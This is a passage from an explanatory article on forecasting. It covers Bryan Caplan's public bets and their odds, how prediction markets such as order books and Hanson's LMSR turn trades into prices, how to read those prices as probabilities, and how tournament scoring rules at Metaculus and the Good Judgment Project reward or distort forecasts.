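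Caplan will probably spoil the record by losing two later bets. In 2014 he bet the economist Yoram Bauman that average global temperatures for 2015–2029 would be no more than 0.05°C above the average for the previous 15 years. Bauman reports at Stand-Up Economist (2026) that Caplan can now win only if the next four years are about 1.24°C colder than the last eleven. Tabarrok took the same side and will almost certainly lose too. Caplan also bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get at least an A− on five of Caplan's six most recent midterm exams by January 2029. Within three months, GPT-4 got an A on one of them. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, and AI models have improved greatly since then.

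In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 1, 2020. He was lucky to win, because Britain left 30 days after the deadline. Some readers at Bet On It thought he deserved the win anyway, because the original dispute was about whether the EU would collapse.

Caplan accepts that a single bet shows little. But when he had won 14 bets out of 14, he wrote at Econlib (2017) that such a record almost certainly reflects superior knowledge. The chance of winning 24 coin tosses in a row is about 1 in 17 million. If he accepts only bets that he has a 95% chance of winning, however, his chance of winning all 24 is 29%, and at 98% it is 62%. A long streak can therefore come from recognizing safe bets and declining the rest. Commenters on Gelman's blog noted that Caplan hasn't said how many bets he turned down.

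Caplan is open about how he chooses his bets. At Econlib (2016), he credited his success to "numeracy and normalcy" and advised others to target thinkers who say, "This time it's different." One critic, a reader who had worked at a hedge fund, said that Caplan backs the status quo and finds people who will give him even money on it. The reader added that in financial markets, bets like these bring small, steady profits until one loss wipes them out.

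Many of the bets were at even money, but not all. The table gives the odds on six of them and the chance of winning that Caplan needed to break even. The Ron Paul bet comes from Caplan's *My Complete Bet Inventory*, and the world economy bet from his *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*.

| Caplan's side of the bet | His stake to his opponent's | Break-even chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
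| Ron Paul will not be the next US president (2007) | 200 to 1 | 99.5% | Won |
| US unemployment will fall below 5% within 20 years | 10 to 1 | 91% | Won |
| Elizabeth Warren will not be elected president in 2020 | 2 to 1 | 67% | Won |
| Ted Cruz will not win the 2016 Republican nomination | 1 to 1 | 50% | Won |
| World output will neither quadruple nor halve from its 2024 level by the end of 2044 | 5 to 1 | 83% | Open |
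| Global temperatures will stay roughly flat through 2029 | 1 to 3 | 25% | Almost certain to lose |

A win rate counts all these bets equally. Someone who makes 25 bets like the one on Ron Paul and wins 24 of them has a win rate of 96%, but collects $24 and loses $200, for a net loss of $176. Someone who stakes $10 to win $100 each time and wins 5 out of 25 has a win rate of 20% and makes a profit of $300.

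The same arithmetic applies to people who lose bets. Cowen lost a bet with Caplan about unemployment, but a commenter on Caplan's post about it (2016) pointed out that Cowen only needed to think he had a better than 9% chance of winning to take the bet. If he thought his chance was 10%, he should have expected to lose nine times out of ten.

The even-money wins are better evidence, but mostly about the people who accepted the bets. They suggest that confident commentators will often back unlikely events at terrible odds. They don't show that Caplan forecasts better than a market or an expert would. If the market was paying 10 to 1 on Cruz, the odds implied roughly a 9% chance, and Caplan needed only to look them up to know that betting against Cruz at even money was a bargain.

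One Econlib reader suggested that Caplan publish 50 or 100 predictions a year with probabilities and score them. A former hedge fund employee wanted him to bet in a market instead. At the market's odds, Caplan would have had to risk $50 to win $5 by betting against Cruz, and he could have expected a profit only if Cruz's real chance was below 9%.

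## How does a prediction market turn trades into a probability?

Most prediction markets run an order book, which is a list of open offers to buy and sell. Others use an automatic market maker, which calculates its prices from a formula.

### Trading on an order book

Suppose the order book for Ana and Ben's tram contract looks like this:

| Offers to buy | Offers to sell |
|---|---|
| 100 contracts at 66 cents | 50 contracts at 70 cents |
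| 400 contracts at 63 cents | 200 contracts at 72 cents |

Traders call the highest offer to buy the bid, the lowest offer to sell the ask, and the gap between them the spread. According to Polymarket's *Prices & Orderbook*, the company displays the midpoint of the spread, here 68 cents. If the spread is wider than 10 cents, the company displays the price of the last trade instead. A newspaper would report the 68-cent midpoint as a 68% chance, although nobody can buy or sell at that price at this moment.

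Ana, who thinks the probability is 80%, wants 100 contracts immediately. She buys 50 at 70 cents and 50 at 72, for a total of $71. The lowest ask is now 72 cents, so the midpoint rises to 69. She could instead have bid 68 cents and waited for a seller, which would have been cheaper, but perhaps nobody would have sold to her. Her bid would also have raised the midpoint to 69, so the displayed price can move without any trade.

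Ben, who thinks the probability is 50%, can take the 66-cent bid for Yes without owning any contracts by buying the opposite contract, "No", for 34 cents. When one person offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No, Polymarket takes the combined dollar and creates one contract of each kind. A new market gets its first price the same way.

A midpoint doesn't show how much money traders have offered at the prices around it. In an example from Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, traders are offering 5,010 Yes contracts at 74 cents and bidding for 75,000 at 71 cents. Someone could buy everything on offer at 74 cents for about $3,700. Using up the bids at 71 cents would mean buying 75,000 No contracts at 29 cents, for $21,750. It would therefore take much less money to push the price up than down.

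People also have to decide whether to accept an existing offer or post their own. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Whelan, 2025) models this choice on Betfair, a British betting exchange. In the model, people with the strongest beliefs accept existing offers to be sure of getting their bet. People with somewhat weaker beliefs post offers at better odds and risk finding no taker. People with beliefs close to the average don't bet, so their opinions don't directly affect the price.

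### Trading with an automatic market maker

An order book works badly when few people are interested in a question. If Ana is the only person who has studied the tram project, she may find nobody to trade with, and her knowledge never reaches the price. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, set out to solve this "thin market" problem. His solution, the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), is a formula for an automatic trader that will always buy or sell. (It is also a scoring rule that successive traders share, which explains the name.)

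Let *y* be the number of Yes contracts that traders hold and *n* the number of No contracts. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, give the cost function, which for a yes-or-no question is

*C*(*y*, *n*) = *b* ln(exp(*y*/*b*) + exp(*n*/*b*)),

where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*, and the operator chooses *b* beforehand. Anyone who buys contracts pays the amount by which the purchase raises *C*. The price of the next tiny fraction of a Yes contract is the slope of *C* as *y* increases:

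price of Yes = exp(*y*/*b*) / (exp(*y*/*b*) + exp(*n*/*b*)).

With no contracts outstanding, both exponentials equal 1 and the price is 50 cents. Suppose *b* is 250 and Ana buys 100 Yes contracts. The price rises to exp(0.4)/(exp(0.4) + 1), or 59.87 cents. She pays 250 × (ln(exp(0.4) + 1) − ln 2) = $54.97, an average of 54.97 cents per contract. The average is higher than the starting price because the price rises as she buys.

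The Good Judgment Project, a research team in the IARPA forecasting tournament, ran LMSR markets with *b* = 250 and contracts worth $100 in play money. In those markets, the same purchase moved the price from $50 to $59.87. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the average price as $55.02, but the cost formula gives $54.97.

If Ana has enough money and cares only about her average gain, she should keep buying until the price reaches 80 cents. She would buy about 347 contracts for $229. She gains $117.50 if the line opens on time and loses $229 if it doesn't, so with her estimate of 80%, her expected gain is about $48.

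Ben, who thinks the probability is 50%, then buys 347 No contracts for $117.50, which returns the price to 50 cents. Ana profits if the line opens, and Ben profits if it doesn't. Either way, the winner's gain equals the loser's loss, so the operator breaks even. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that the operator's cost depends only on the first and last prices, however many people trade in between.

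If the event happens, the operator loses *b* ln(final price/starting price). With a starting price of 50 cents, the operator loses most when traders push the price to almost $1 and turn out to be right. The loss is then *b* ln 2, which is $173 when *b* is 250. In the Good Judgment Project's market, the maximum loss was $17,329 of play money per question. If traders push the price in the wrong direction, the operator makes a profit.

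An operator who has her own estimate of an event's probability can save money on average by opening the market at that price. Suppose she thinks the event has a 10% chance and opens the market at 10 cents. With *b* at 250, she could lose as much as $576 if the event happens, but if her estimate is right, her expected loss is at most $81.

The table shows what happens when the operator changes *b* in a market that starts at 50 cents.

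| *b* | Price after someone buys 100 contracts | Ana's expected gain from moving the price to 80 cents | Operator's maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 98.2 cents | $5 | $17 |
| 250 | 59.9 cents | $48 | $173 |
| 2,500 | 51.0 cents | $482 | $1,733 |

A small *b* lets one careless trader distort the price and gives informed people little reason to correct it. A large *b* rewards them well, but Ana would need $2,291 to move the price to 80 cents. A LessWrong post, *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, suggests choosing *b* according to how important the question is. Chen and Pennock call the choice more art than science. They describe a modified version in which *b* grows as people trade, so the operator doesn't have to guess how popular the question will be.

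### Who pays the informed traders?

Ana will spend a week reading construction reports only if she expects to profit from it. Traders on an order book can't all profit, because one trader's gain is another's loss, and the exchange may also take a fee. Under the conditions of the no-trade theorem, nobody would trade. Informed traders therefore need someone on the other side who is mistaken or has another reason to trade.

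Dana, who bought contracts to insure her café, is one such person. If her estimate was right, the $1,500 she expected to lose was an expected gain for the people who sold her the contracts. Other people trade for entertainment, or out of loyalty to a team or candidate. Economists often use the term "noise traders" for people who trade for reasons unrelated to information. Chen and Pennock explain that noise traders' losses make trading profitable on average for rational traders, which gets around the no-trade theorem.

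Noise traders can also distort the price. If many of them want to back the same baseball team, its price will be too high unless enough profit-seekers are willing to bet against it.

Akey, Grégoire and colleagues studied 588 million trades on Polymarket in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders tended to post offers, and unsuccessful ones tended to accept them. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) examines about a day of trading in contracts on whether Bitcoin would rise or fall over five minutes. Traders who regularly posted offers finished $45,300 ahead, and retail traders finished $66,700 behind. The regular offer-posters made over 91% of their profit when the contracts paid out, and the rest from buying and selling beforehand. They held contracts that were worth more than they had paid,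 which could be because they knew more about Bitcoin or because other people overpaid.

With an LMSR, the operator can supply the profit, so even purely rational traders have a reason to trade. The operator's maximum loss is in effect a budget for buying a forecast. This makes sense for a company that wants to know whether a product will ship on time. A market on a matter of public interest is harder to fund because, as the LessWrong post notes, the operator pays for information that everyone else can read for free.

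A subsidy doesn't guarantee that people will reveal what they know at once. Under the LMSR, someone who can trade only once does best on average by moving the price to her true belief. Chen and Pennock point out that if she can trade repeatedly, she may do better by moving the price the wrong way, letting others follow, and then profiting when she corrects it. On an order book, a trader who alone knows something may buy gradually so that she doesn't reveal it before she has finished.

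### The marginal trader hypothesis

The marginal trader hypothesis is the usual explanation for how a price can be accurate when many traders are biased or poorly informed. Forsythe and colleagues proposed it in 1992 to explain the accuracy of the Iowa Electronic Markets. They suggested that a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price. When biased traders push the price too high or too low, the unbiased traders trade against them until doing so is no longer profitable.

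*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) tested the idea on Kalshi's election markets in the month before the 2024 presidential election. The traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. People who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the party they bet on was uncorrelated with how their neighborhoods voted.

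This fits the hypothesis, although a neighborhood's vote is only a rough guide to one resident's politics, and a single election is a small test. Crane and Strumpf also looked at PredictIt, an exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract. In its 2016 presidential market, registered Democrats put 36% of their shares on Donald Trump, while registered Republicans put 58% on him. They argue that the limit stopped profit-seekers from trading enough to set the price. That is plausible, but the two markets also differed in candidates, users and how the researchers measured party loyalty.

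Researchers who studied 1.7 million Polymarket accounts also found that a small group is responsible for most of the movement of prices toward the truth. *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, their article in City AM, reports that this group makes up about 3% of accounts and earns profits persistently. According to The Jerusalem Post, 44% of the accounts classified as skilled in one sample were still skilled in another, compared with about 10% for actively managed mutual funds. Large profits were a poor sign of skill, since only 12% of the biggest winners beat a benchmark based on 10,000 random simulations of their own trading.

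### What does a price of 50 cents mean?

The traders in a prediction market, not the market itself, hold beliefs about the probability, and they disagree. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed that the price need not equal the average of their beliefs. Polymarket, however, tells its users that the price "directly represents the market's belief" in the probability.

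In Manski's model, traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain. Each has a fixed budget that is unrelated to her beliefs and too small to affect the price. A trader spends her whole budget on Yes if she believes its probability is higher than its price, π, and on No if she believes it is lower.

Let *s* be the share of the money that belongs to people whose beliefs are above the price. For each dollar in the market, they can buy *s*/π Yes contracts, and everyone else can buy (1 − *s*)/(1 − π) No contracts. Every Yes contract has a matching No, so these two quantities must be equal:

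*s*/π = (1 − *s*)/(1 − π), which gives *s* = π.

Therefore, at a price of 33 cents, a third of the money belongs to people who believe the probability is above 33%, and two-thirds belongs to people who believe it is below. The price doesn't show how far their estimates are from 33%.

Under this condition, the average belief is lowest when a share π of the traders hold beliefs barely above the price π and the rest are at zero, which gives an average of about π × π = π². It is highest when a share π are at 100% and the rest are just below the price, which gives about π + (1 − π)π = 2π − π². The average belief could therefore be anywhere between 25% and 75% at a price of 50 cents, and between 81% and 99% at 90 cents.

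Suppose ten traders have $100 each. Five think an event has a 90% chance of happening and five think it has a 45% chance, for an average of 67.5%. The price is 50 cents, because at that price the five optimists spend their $500 on 1,000 Yes contracts and the five pessimists spend theirs on 1,000 No contracts. If five instead think the chance is 55% and five think it is 10%, the average falls to 32.5%, but they buy the same contracts and the price is still 50 cents.

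The result still holds if traders learn from the price and move their beliefs partway toward it, because they stay on the same side of it and make the same trades. It also holds if richer traders have different beliefs from poorer ones, but then each belief has to be weighted by the money behind it rather than counted once per person.

Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called an earlier draft of Manski's paper "something of a red herring." Advocates of markets claim that the price is a good forecast, whether or not it matches the average belief, and Manski didn't offer a better way to combine what people know. This is a fair defense of using prices to forecast, and it can be tested by comparing prices with how often the events happen. But it doesn't help someone who wants to infer traders' beliefs from a price.

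Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, objected to the assumption that people bet everything they have. They gave their traders logarithmic utility, under which going from $100 to $200 matters as much as going from $200 to $400. Such traders bet more when they disagree more with the price, but they avoid risking total ruin. A trader with wealth *w* and belief *q* chooses the number of contracts *x* that maximizes

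*q* ln(*w* + *x*(1 − π)) + (1 − *q*) ln(*w* − *x*π).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

*x* = *w*(*q* − π)/(π(1 − π)).

A negative *x* means she bets against the event. Purchases and sales must cancel out, so the sum of *w*(*q* − π) over all traders is zero. The price is therefore the sum of *wq* divided by the sum of *w*, which is the average belief weighted by wealth.

If Ana and Ben each have $100, the price is 65 cents. Ana buys about 66 contracts for $43, and Ben takes the other side for $23. If Ana has $300 instead, the price rises to 72.5 cents. The two groups of ten traders, which produced the same price under Manski's assumptions, would now produce prices of 67.5 and 32.5 cents.

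Steven Gjerstad reached the same result independently in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*. Logarithmic utility isn't a very realistic description of individual bettors. Whelan notes that it often implies staking a large fraction of one's wealth on a modest advantage, whereas the average bet on Betfair in 2024 was about £13. Whelan also cites a proof by He and Treich that, within a standard family of utility functions, only logarithmic utility always makes the price equal the average.

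Wolfers and Zitzewitz therefore modelled traders with other attitudes to risk. When beliefs were spread evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, the price was usually within a percentage point of the average belief, except when traders were risk-neutral, as in Manski's model, which they regard as the worst case. The gap widened as beliefs became more spread out and was largest at prices near zero or $1.

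They also compared market prices with people's stated beliefs. In a contest with about 1,320 forecasts per football game, prices were generally close to the average or median forecast, though somewhat further from 50%. The contestants weren't necessarily the people trading, and the comparison leaves out the 40% of them who often forecast 0% or 100%. People disagreed much more in a survey about the stock market, where estimates of the chance that it would rise at least 10% in a year averaged 31%, with a standard deviation of 25 points. With beliefs so widely spread, assumptions about risk substantially changed the price the model predicted.

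A market price estimates traders' average belief reasonably well when they mostly agree, but poorly when they are deeply divided. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes a further bias toward 50% on questions that take years to resolve, caused by the cost of tying up money.

### Real money and play money

In all these results, people who bet more have more influence on the price. In a real-money market, how much people bet depends on their wealth and willingness to take risks, as well as their confidence. Suppose Ana has $100 to bet, Ben has $900, and both have logarithmic utility. The price is then 53 cents, close to Ben's belief, even if he made his money selling furniture and knows nothing about trams.

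A play-money market can start all traders with the same amount, as the Good Judgment Project did by giving each one $10,000. If Ana and Ben were the only traders, the price would then be 65 cents. After that, their influence depends on their results. If the line opens on time, Ana finishes with $12,308 and Ben with $7,692, so her opinion gets 62% of the weight in the next market. If it doesn't, she drops to $5,714 and he rises to $14,286.

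Real-money markets also shift weight toward successful traders. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) lists this as one of the theoretical attractions of markets, since overconfident people lose money over time. But a rich trader with poor judgment can keep adding outside money, which a play-money operator can prevent.

Traders who lose play money lose only status, so they may trade carelessly or take wild risks to reach the top of the rankings. But Dana would have no reason to insure her café with play money, so hedging wouldn't affect the price, and the operator can subsidize an LMSR without spending real money.

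The evidence suggests that the choice between real and play money matters less than one might expect. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared real-money and play-money markets on football games in 2004 and found them about equally accurate. In the 2003 season of the football contest, two mock entrants copied market prices, one from a real-money exchange and the other from a play-money one. They finished seventh and ninth out of almost 2,000.

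## How do forecasting tournaments reward and combine forecasts?

In a market, traders determine how much each opinion counts by how much of their own money they bet. Tournament organizers instead need one formula to score each person and another to combine everyone's probabilities.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose a tournament opens the tram question on September 23, when 100 days of forecasting remain. Ana enters 80% on the 21st day. On the 71st day, after a successful test run, she raises her forecast to 90%. The tram line opens on December 31.

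The Good Judgment Project scored people for every day that a question was open. According to Atanasov and colleagues, it carried over the latest forecast of anyone who didn't update. For the days before someone's first forecast, it filled in the average score of the people who were already forecasting. If that average was 0.20, Ana scores 0.20 for 20 days, 0.04 for 50 days and 0.01 for 30 days, which averages 0.063. (The project used the 0 to 2 version of the Brier score, so its figure would be twice that.)

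Daily scoring rewards people for being right early, but it can go wrong when a question resolves ahead of schedule. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found such a flaw at Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, which averaged scores over the days before a question closed. Suppose a prime minister has a 10% chance of resigning within two weeks and will otherwise certainly stay for the rest of the year. If he resigns, those two weeks are the whole question. If he stays, they are only 2/52 of it. Someone who states *p* for the first two weeks, and zero after that, has an expected score of

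0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52)*p*²,

which is best when *p* is 74%, although she believes 10%.

Metaculus avoids this by fixing the weight of each day in advance. According to its *Scores FAQ*, if a question resolves early, the remaining days still count, with scores of zero. As a result, people who were right sometimes complain that their scores are small.

### The price of a confident mistake

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability someone gave to what happened. Higher is better, and the best possible score is zero. Metaculus's Baseline score rescales this so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer would earn 100. The table shows how a forecast is scored when the event doesn't happen.

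| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Metaculus Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.64 | −1.61 | −132 |
| 99% | 0.980 | −4.61 | −564 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | −6.91 | −897 |

Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the Brier score if the forecast is wrong, but makes the logarithmic score much worse. To match the score from always saying 50%, someone who says 99.9% needs three correct forecasts for every wrong one under the Brier score, and nine under the logarithmic score. A wrong forecast of 100% would get a logarithmic score of minus infinity. *Who has the best probabilities* (MacKay, 2025) compares this to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer play. Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

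The Brier and logarithmic scores also treat small errors differently. If the true probability is 51% and a forecaster says 50%, her expected Brier score is 0.0001 worse than a perfect forecaster's. If the true probability is 2% and she says 1%, the difference is again 0.0001, although her estimate is only half the true probability. The logarithmic score penalizes the second error about 20 times as much as the first. Metaculus wants good forecasts of rare events with serious consequences, so it prefers the logarithmic score.

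With more than two outcomes, the Brier score can also give an odd ranking. In MacKay's example, one person gives Brazil a 55% chance of beating Ghana, a 45% chance of a draw and no chance of a loss. Another gives 50%, 30% and 20%. Brazil wins, but the second person gets the better Brier score, because that score also depends on how each person divided the remaining probability between the other outcomes. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability each gave to a Brazilian win, so the first person scores better.

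### From many forecasts to one

The Good Judgment Project combined forecasts in three steps, which made it somewhat more accurate than a plain average would have been. It dropped old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and then extremized the result, meaning that it moved the average away from 50%. If *p* is the weighted average, the extremized forecast is

*p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*).

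Setting *a* to 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and larger values push it further toward 0% or 100%. Suppose five people have forecast the tram question.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Last updated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | Yesterday | 3 |
| Ben | 50% | Yesterday | 1 |
| Cara | 65% | Two days ago | 2 |
| Dana | 80% | Three days ago | 1 |
| Eli | 30% | Ten weeks ago | Dropped |

The plain average of all five forecasts is 61%. Dropping Eli's old forecast raises it to 69%, and applying the weights raises it to 71.4%, or odds of 5 to 2. With *a* = 2, the formula squares both sides of the odds to give 25 to 4, or 86%. Extremizing improves the Brier score from 0.08 to 0.02 if the line opens on time, but worsens it from 0.51 to 0.74 if the line is late.

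The project chose its settings using data from earlier seasons. In the last season, it kept the most recent 20% of forecasts from its ordinary teams, gave the most accurate person about 16 times the weight of the median one, and set *a* to 1.5. For its elite teams, it kept the most recent 73%, gave the most accurate person 13 times the median weight, and set *a* to 1.32. The weights also depended on how often people updated their forecasts and how well they scored on tests of intelligence and political knowledge. Metaculus's Community Prediction is simpler, taking the median forecast with more weight on recent ones.

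*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) explains that a crowd's average forecast should be moved closer to 0% or 100% because averaging makes it too cautious in two ways. The first is that forecasts near 0% or 100% have more room to err toward the middle. Suppose the evidence justifies 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. If one person overstates the odds by a factor of three and another understates them by the same factor, they say 98% and 86%, which average to 92%. Taking the median of a large group avoids this problem.

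The second is that people allow for what they don't know, even when someone else in the crowd knows it. Suppose Ana and Ben both start at 50%. Ana learns that workers have finished the track, and Ben learns that the agency has trained its drivers. Each raises their forecast to 70%, so the average is 70%. But if the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who knew both would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and get 84%. Extremizing with *a* = 2 gives the same answer. If Ana and Ben had instead read the same article, 70% would be right, and extremizing would make the forecast overconfident. The best value of *a* therefore depends on how much information people share, which organizers can't observe directly.

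The formula also assumes that 50% is the starting point. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that a forecast should instead move away from the prior probability, the probability before anyone had special information. Suppose a type of accident normally has a 5% chance, and two inspectors with independent evidence each raise their estimate to 20%. Their combined evidence justifies an estimate of about 54%, but the formula with *a* = 2 would lower their 20% average to 6%.

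Another danger is choosing *a* after seeing the results. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* points out that some value will nearly always look good in hindsight. Choosing *a* from earlier seasons' data avoids this problem, but it doesn't help if the scoring rule is flawed. Sempere and Lawsen show that Good Judgment Open's rule could reward extremizing even when the original forecast was right. They worry that researchers who tune their formulas to such a rule will build its errors into them, although they think the Good Judgment Project's lead in the IARPA tournament was too large to be explained this way.

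### Why prizes encourage bold forecasts

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts when people want the best score on average. But most tournaments reward only the people near the top, with money or a title such as "superforecaster", which the Good Judgment Project gave to its top 2%.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two contestants and one question. Ana thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and knows that her rival will forecast 90%. If she forecasts 80%, she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning, because she wins only if the event doesn't happen. Forecasting 91% raises that chance to 80%, because she then wins if the event happens.

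The problem remains with more people and more questions. Suppose eleven people enter a contest with ten questions, and all of them know that every event has a 50% chance. If they all say 50%, they tie, and each has a 9% chance of getting the only prize. Now suppose Ana instead picks a side at random on each question and gives it 60%. She scores 0.16 when she is right and 0.36 when she is wrong, so she beats the others' 0.25 average if she gets at least six right. Her expected score gets worse, from 0.25 to 0.26, but her chance of winning rises from 9% to 38% (386/1,024). With 100 questions, the same strategy would win only about 14% of the time.

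Distorting forecasts helps a forecaster less when her rivals disagree with one another. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with five questions about quantities and 30 rivals of varying skill. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she reported them honestly, and 17.3% of the time when she distorted two of her forecasts. With ten or more questions, distorting one forecast helped much less.

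Some people do play this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 college basketball contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modeled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. A leader has the opposite incentive. With a few games left in his mathematics department's World Cup tournament, MacKay was first and his head of department was second. MacKay made his last forecasts more cautious to protect his lead, then realized that they almost matched the bookmakers' odds, which the head of department had been copying.

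Even if everyone is honest, the winner may just be lucky. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors ranging from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The best forecasters gave nearly identical forecasts and got nearly identical scores, while a few of the many contestants with moderate errors happened to err toward what actually occurred and so scored higher. When Aldous added 15 points to everyone's errors, the better forecasters won more often. The simulation probably exaggerates the problem, because it treats people's errors as unrelated, whereas people who read the same news often make the same mistakes.

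### Easy questions, copying and secrecy

Scoring people by their average Brier score encourages them to avoid hard questions. Suppose Ana's average is 0.16. If she knows that an event has a 70% chance, her expected score on it is 0.21, so answering would worsen her average in expectation. Sempere and Lawsen prove that with this average she should skip every question whose probability is between 20% and 80%. A tournament meant to help with uncertain events would then lose her forecasts on them.

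Organizers can instead compare each person's score with everyone else's on the same question and add up the differences. That makes hard questions worth answering, but it also rewards copying. Someone who knows nothing about a question can enter the average of the others' forecasts and beat their average score whatever the outcome, as Cara did in the group bet. Copying also makes the aggregate slower to change, because each new forecast has to outweigh many old ones. Before Metaculus changed its rules, one of the two researchers, a top-50 forecaster there, thought that someone could reach the top 100 within months just by copying the median.

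Comparing forecasters with one another also gives them a reason to withhold what they know. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of Metaculus's top ten forecasters had commented on fewer than 20% of the questions they answered. Comments take time to write, so secrecy may not be the main reason, but one top-ten forecaster said he commented less after realizing he was better off not sharing. When a tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize drew few forecasts in its first round, the organizers began requiring at least three comments from each participant.

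### Remedies and current practice

Organizers have tried to fix these problems in several ways:

- **Asking more questions.** Metaculus's bot tournaments, in which AI systems compete for $50,000 each season, have 300 to 500 questions.
- **Ignoring late changes.** For the *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, the organizers based $10,000 in prizes on the forecasts standing on January 17, so nobody could adjust them to protect a lead.
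- **Hiding the crowd's forecast.** Metaculus often conceals the Community Prediction when a question opens, so that people have to think for themselves.
- **Paying for comments.** A 2025 student contest run with RAND, a research organization, offered $7,000 for accuracy and $3,000 for commentary.
- **Scoring teams.** The Good Judgment Project let team members share information and gave each team the median of its members' scores.

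A more thorough solution is to choose the winner by lottery. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a single prize can always give people a strict reason to be honest unless chance helps decide the winner. In their lottery, each of *n* contestants starts with a 1/*n* chance. The organizer subtracts the others' average score from the contestant's own, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and adds 1/*n* times the result to her chance. For Ana and Ben, this gives the same chances as the lottery version of their bet. Honesty is always a contestant's best strategy, but the lottery doesn't reward skill very well. With 100 contestants, even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2% chance of winning. A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough unrelated questions, the most accurate person almost always wins the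 prize.

Paying people in proportion to their scores would be simpler, but in a discussion of *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, a commenter speaking for Metaculus said this could legally count as betting. He thought extreme forecasts would be a poor strategy anyway in contests with more than about 20 questions.

Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked people in tournaments by their total Peer score. A forecaster's Peer score on a question is 100 times the difference between her logarithmic score and the average of everyone else's, weighted by how long each forecast stood. If Ana, Ben and Cara forecast 80%, 50% and 65% throughout and the line opens, they get about 34, −37 and 3. As in the group bet, the scores add up to zero. A skipped question counts as zero, so a forecaster can expect to gain from skipping hard questions only if she expects to do worse on them than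 other people.

Metaculus gives each forecaster a share of the prize money proportional to the square of her total score. People with negative totals get nothing, and Metaculus redistributes any prize below $50 to people with higher scores. On one leaderboard, a forecaster with a score of 3,833 won $4,477 and one with a score of 2,087 won $1,326, so the first had 1.8 times the score and won 3.4 times the money.

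As MacKay warns, paying people in a way that isn't proportional to a proper score generally makes the score improper. The effect is small here if people answer many questions. Suppose Ana has *T* points from other questions and earns *s* on the next one. Her squared total is *T*² + 2*Ts* + *s*². The middle term rewards honesty because it is proportional to *s*, while the last term rewards risk. If *T* is 2,000 and *s* is 50, the middle term is 200,000 and the last is 2,500. The temptation to gamble is much stronger early in a short tournament, when *T* is small.

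### How the three methods are related

Tournaments, bets and automatic markets can all use the same scoring rule, but they differ in what they subtract from a person's score. A tournament that pays by score subtracts nothing, a bet subtracts the opponent's score, as in the Even Odds rule, and a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) market subtracts the score of the previous forecast.

*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2020) considers two people who bet at the midpoint of their beliefs and bet more when they disagree more. If the number of contracts is proportional to the gap between their beliefs, the payoff is proportional to the difference between their Brier scores, even if neither person knows the formula. The person whose belief is closer to the true probability therefore gains on average. If the tram line has a 60% chance,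 Ben's 50% is closer than Ana's 80%, and he gains $3 on average from their bet with a $100 cap.

Hanson's market starts with a single forecast that anyone may change. Whoever changes it receives the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the old one. With logarithmic scores multiplied by *b*, this is the LMSR. If *b* is $100 and Ana moves the price from 50% to 80%, she gains 100 × ln(0.8/0.5) = $47 if the line opens and loses 100 × ln(0.5/0.2) = $92 if it doesn't. This is equivalent to paying $92 for about 139 contracts, each worth $1 if the line opens.

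Suppose Ben then moves the price to 65%. If the line opens, he loses $21, so the sponsor pays out $26 overall, the same as if one person had moved the price directly from 50% to 65%. With a single trader, the market works like a scored forecast.

Copying has very different results under the three arrangements. Suppose Ben forecasts a 50% chance that the tram line will open, Ana learns that the trams have passed their safety tests and forecasts 80%, and Cara copies her. The table shows the results if the line opens, with logarithmic scores multiplied by $100 and a forecast of 50% counted as zero.

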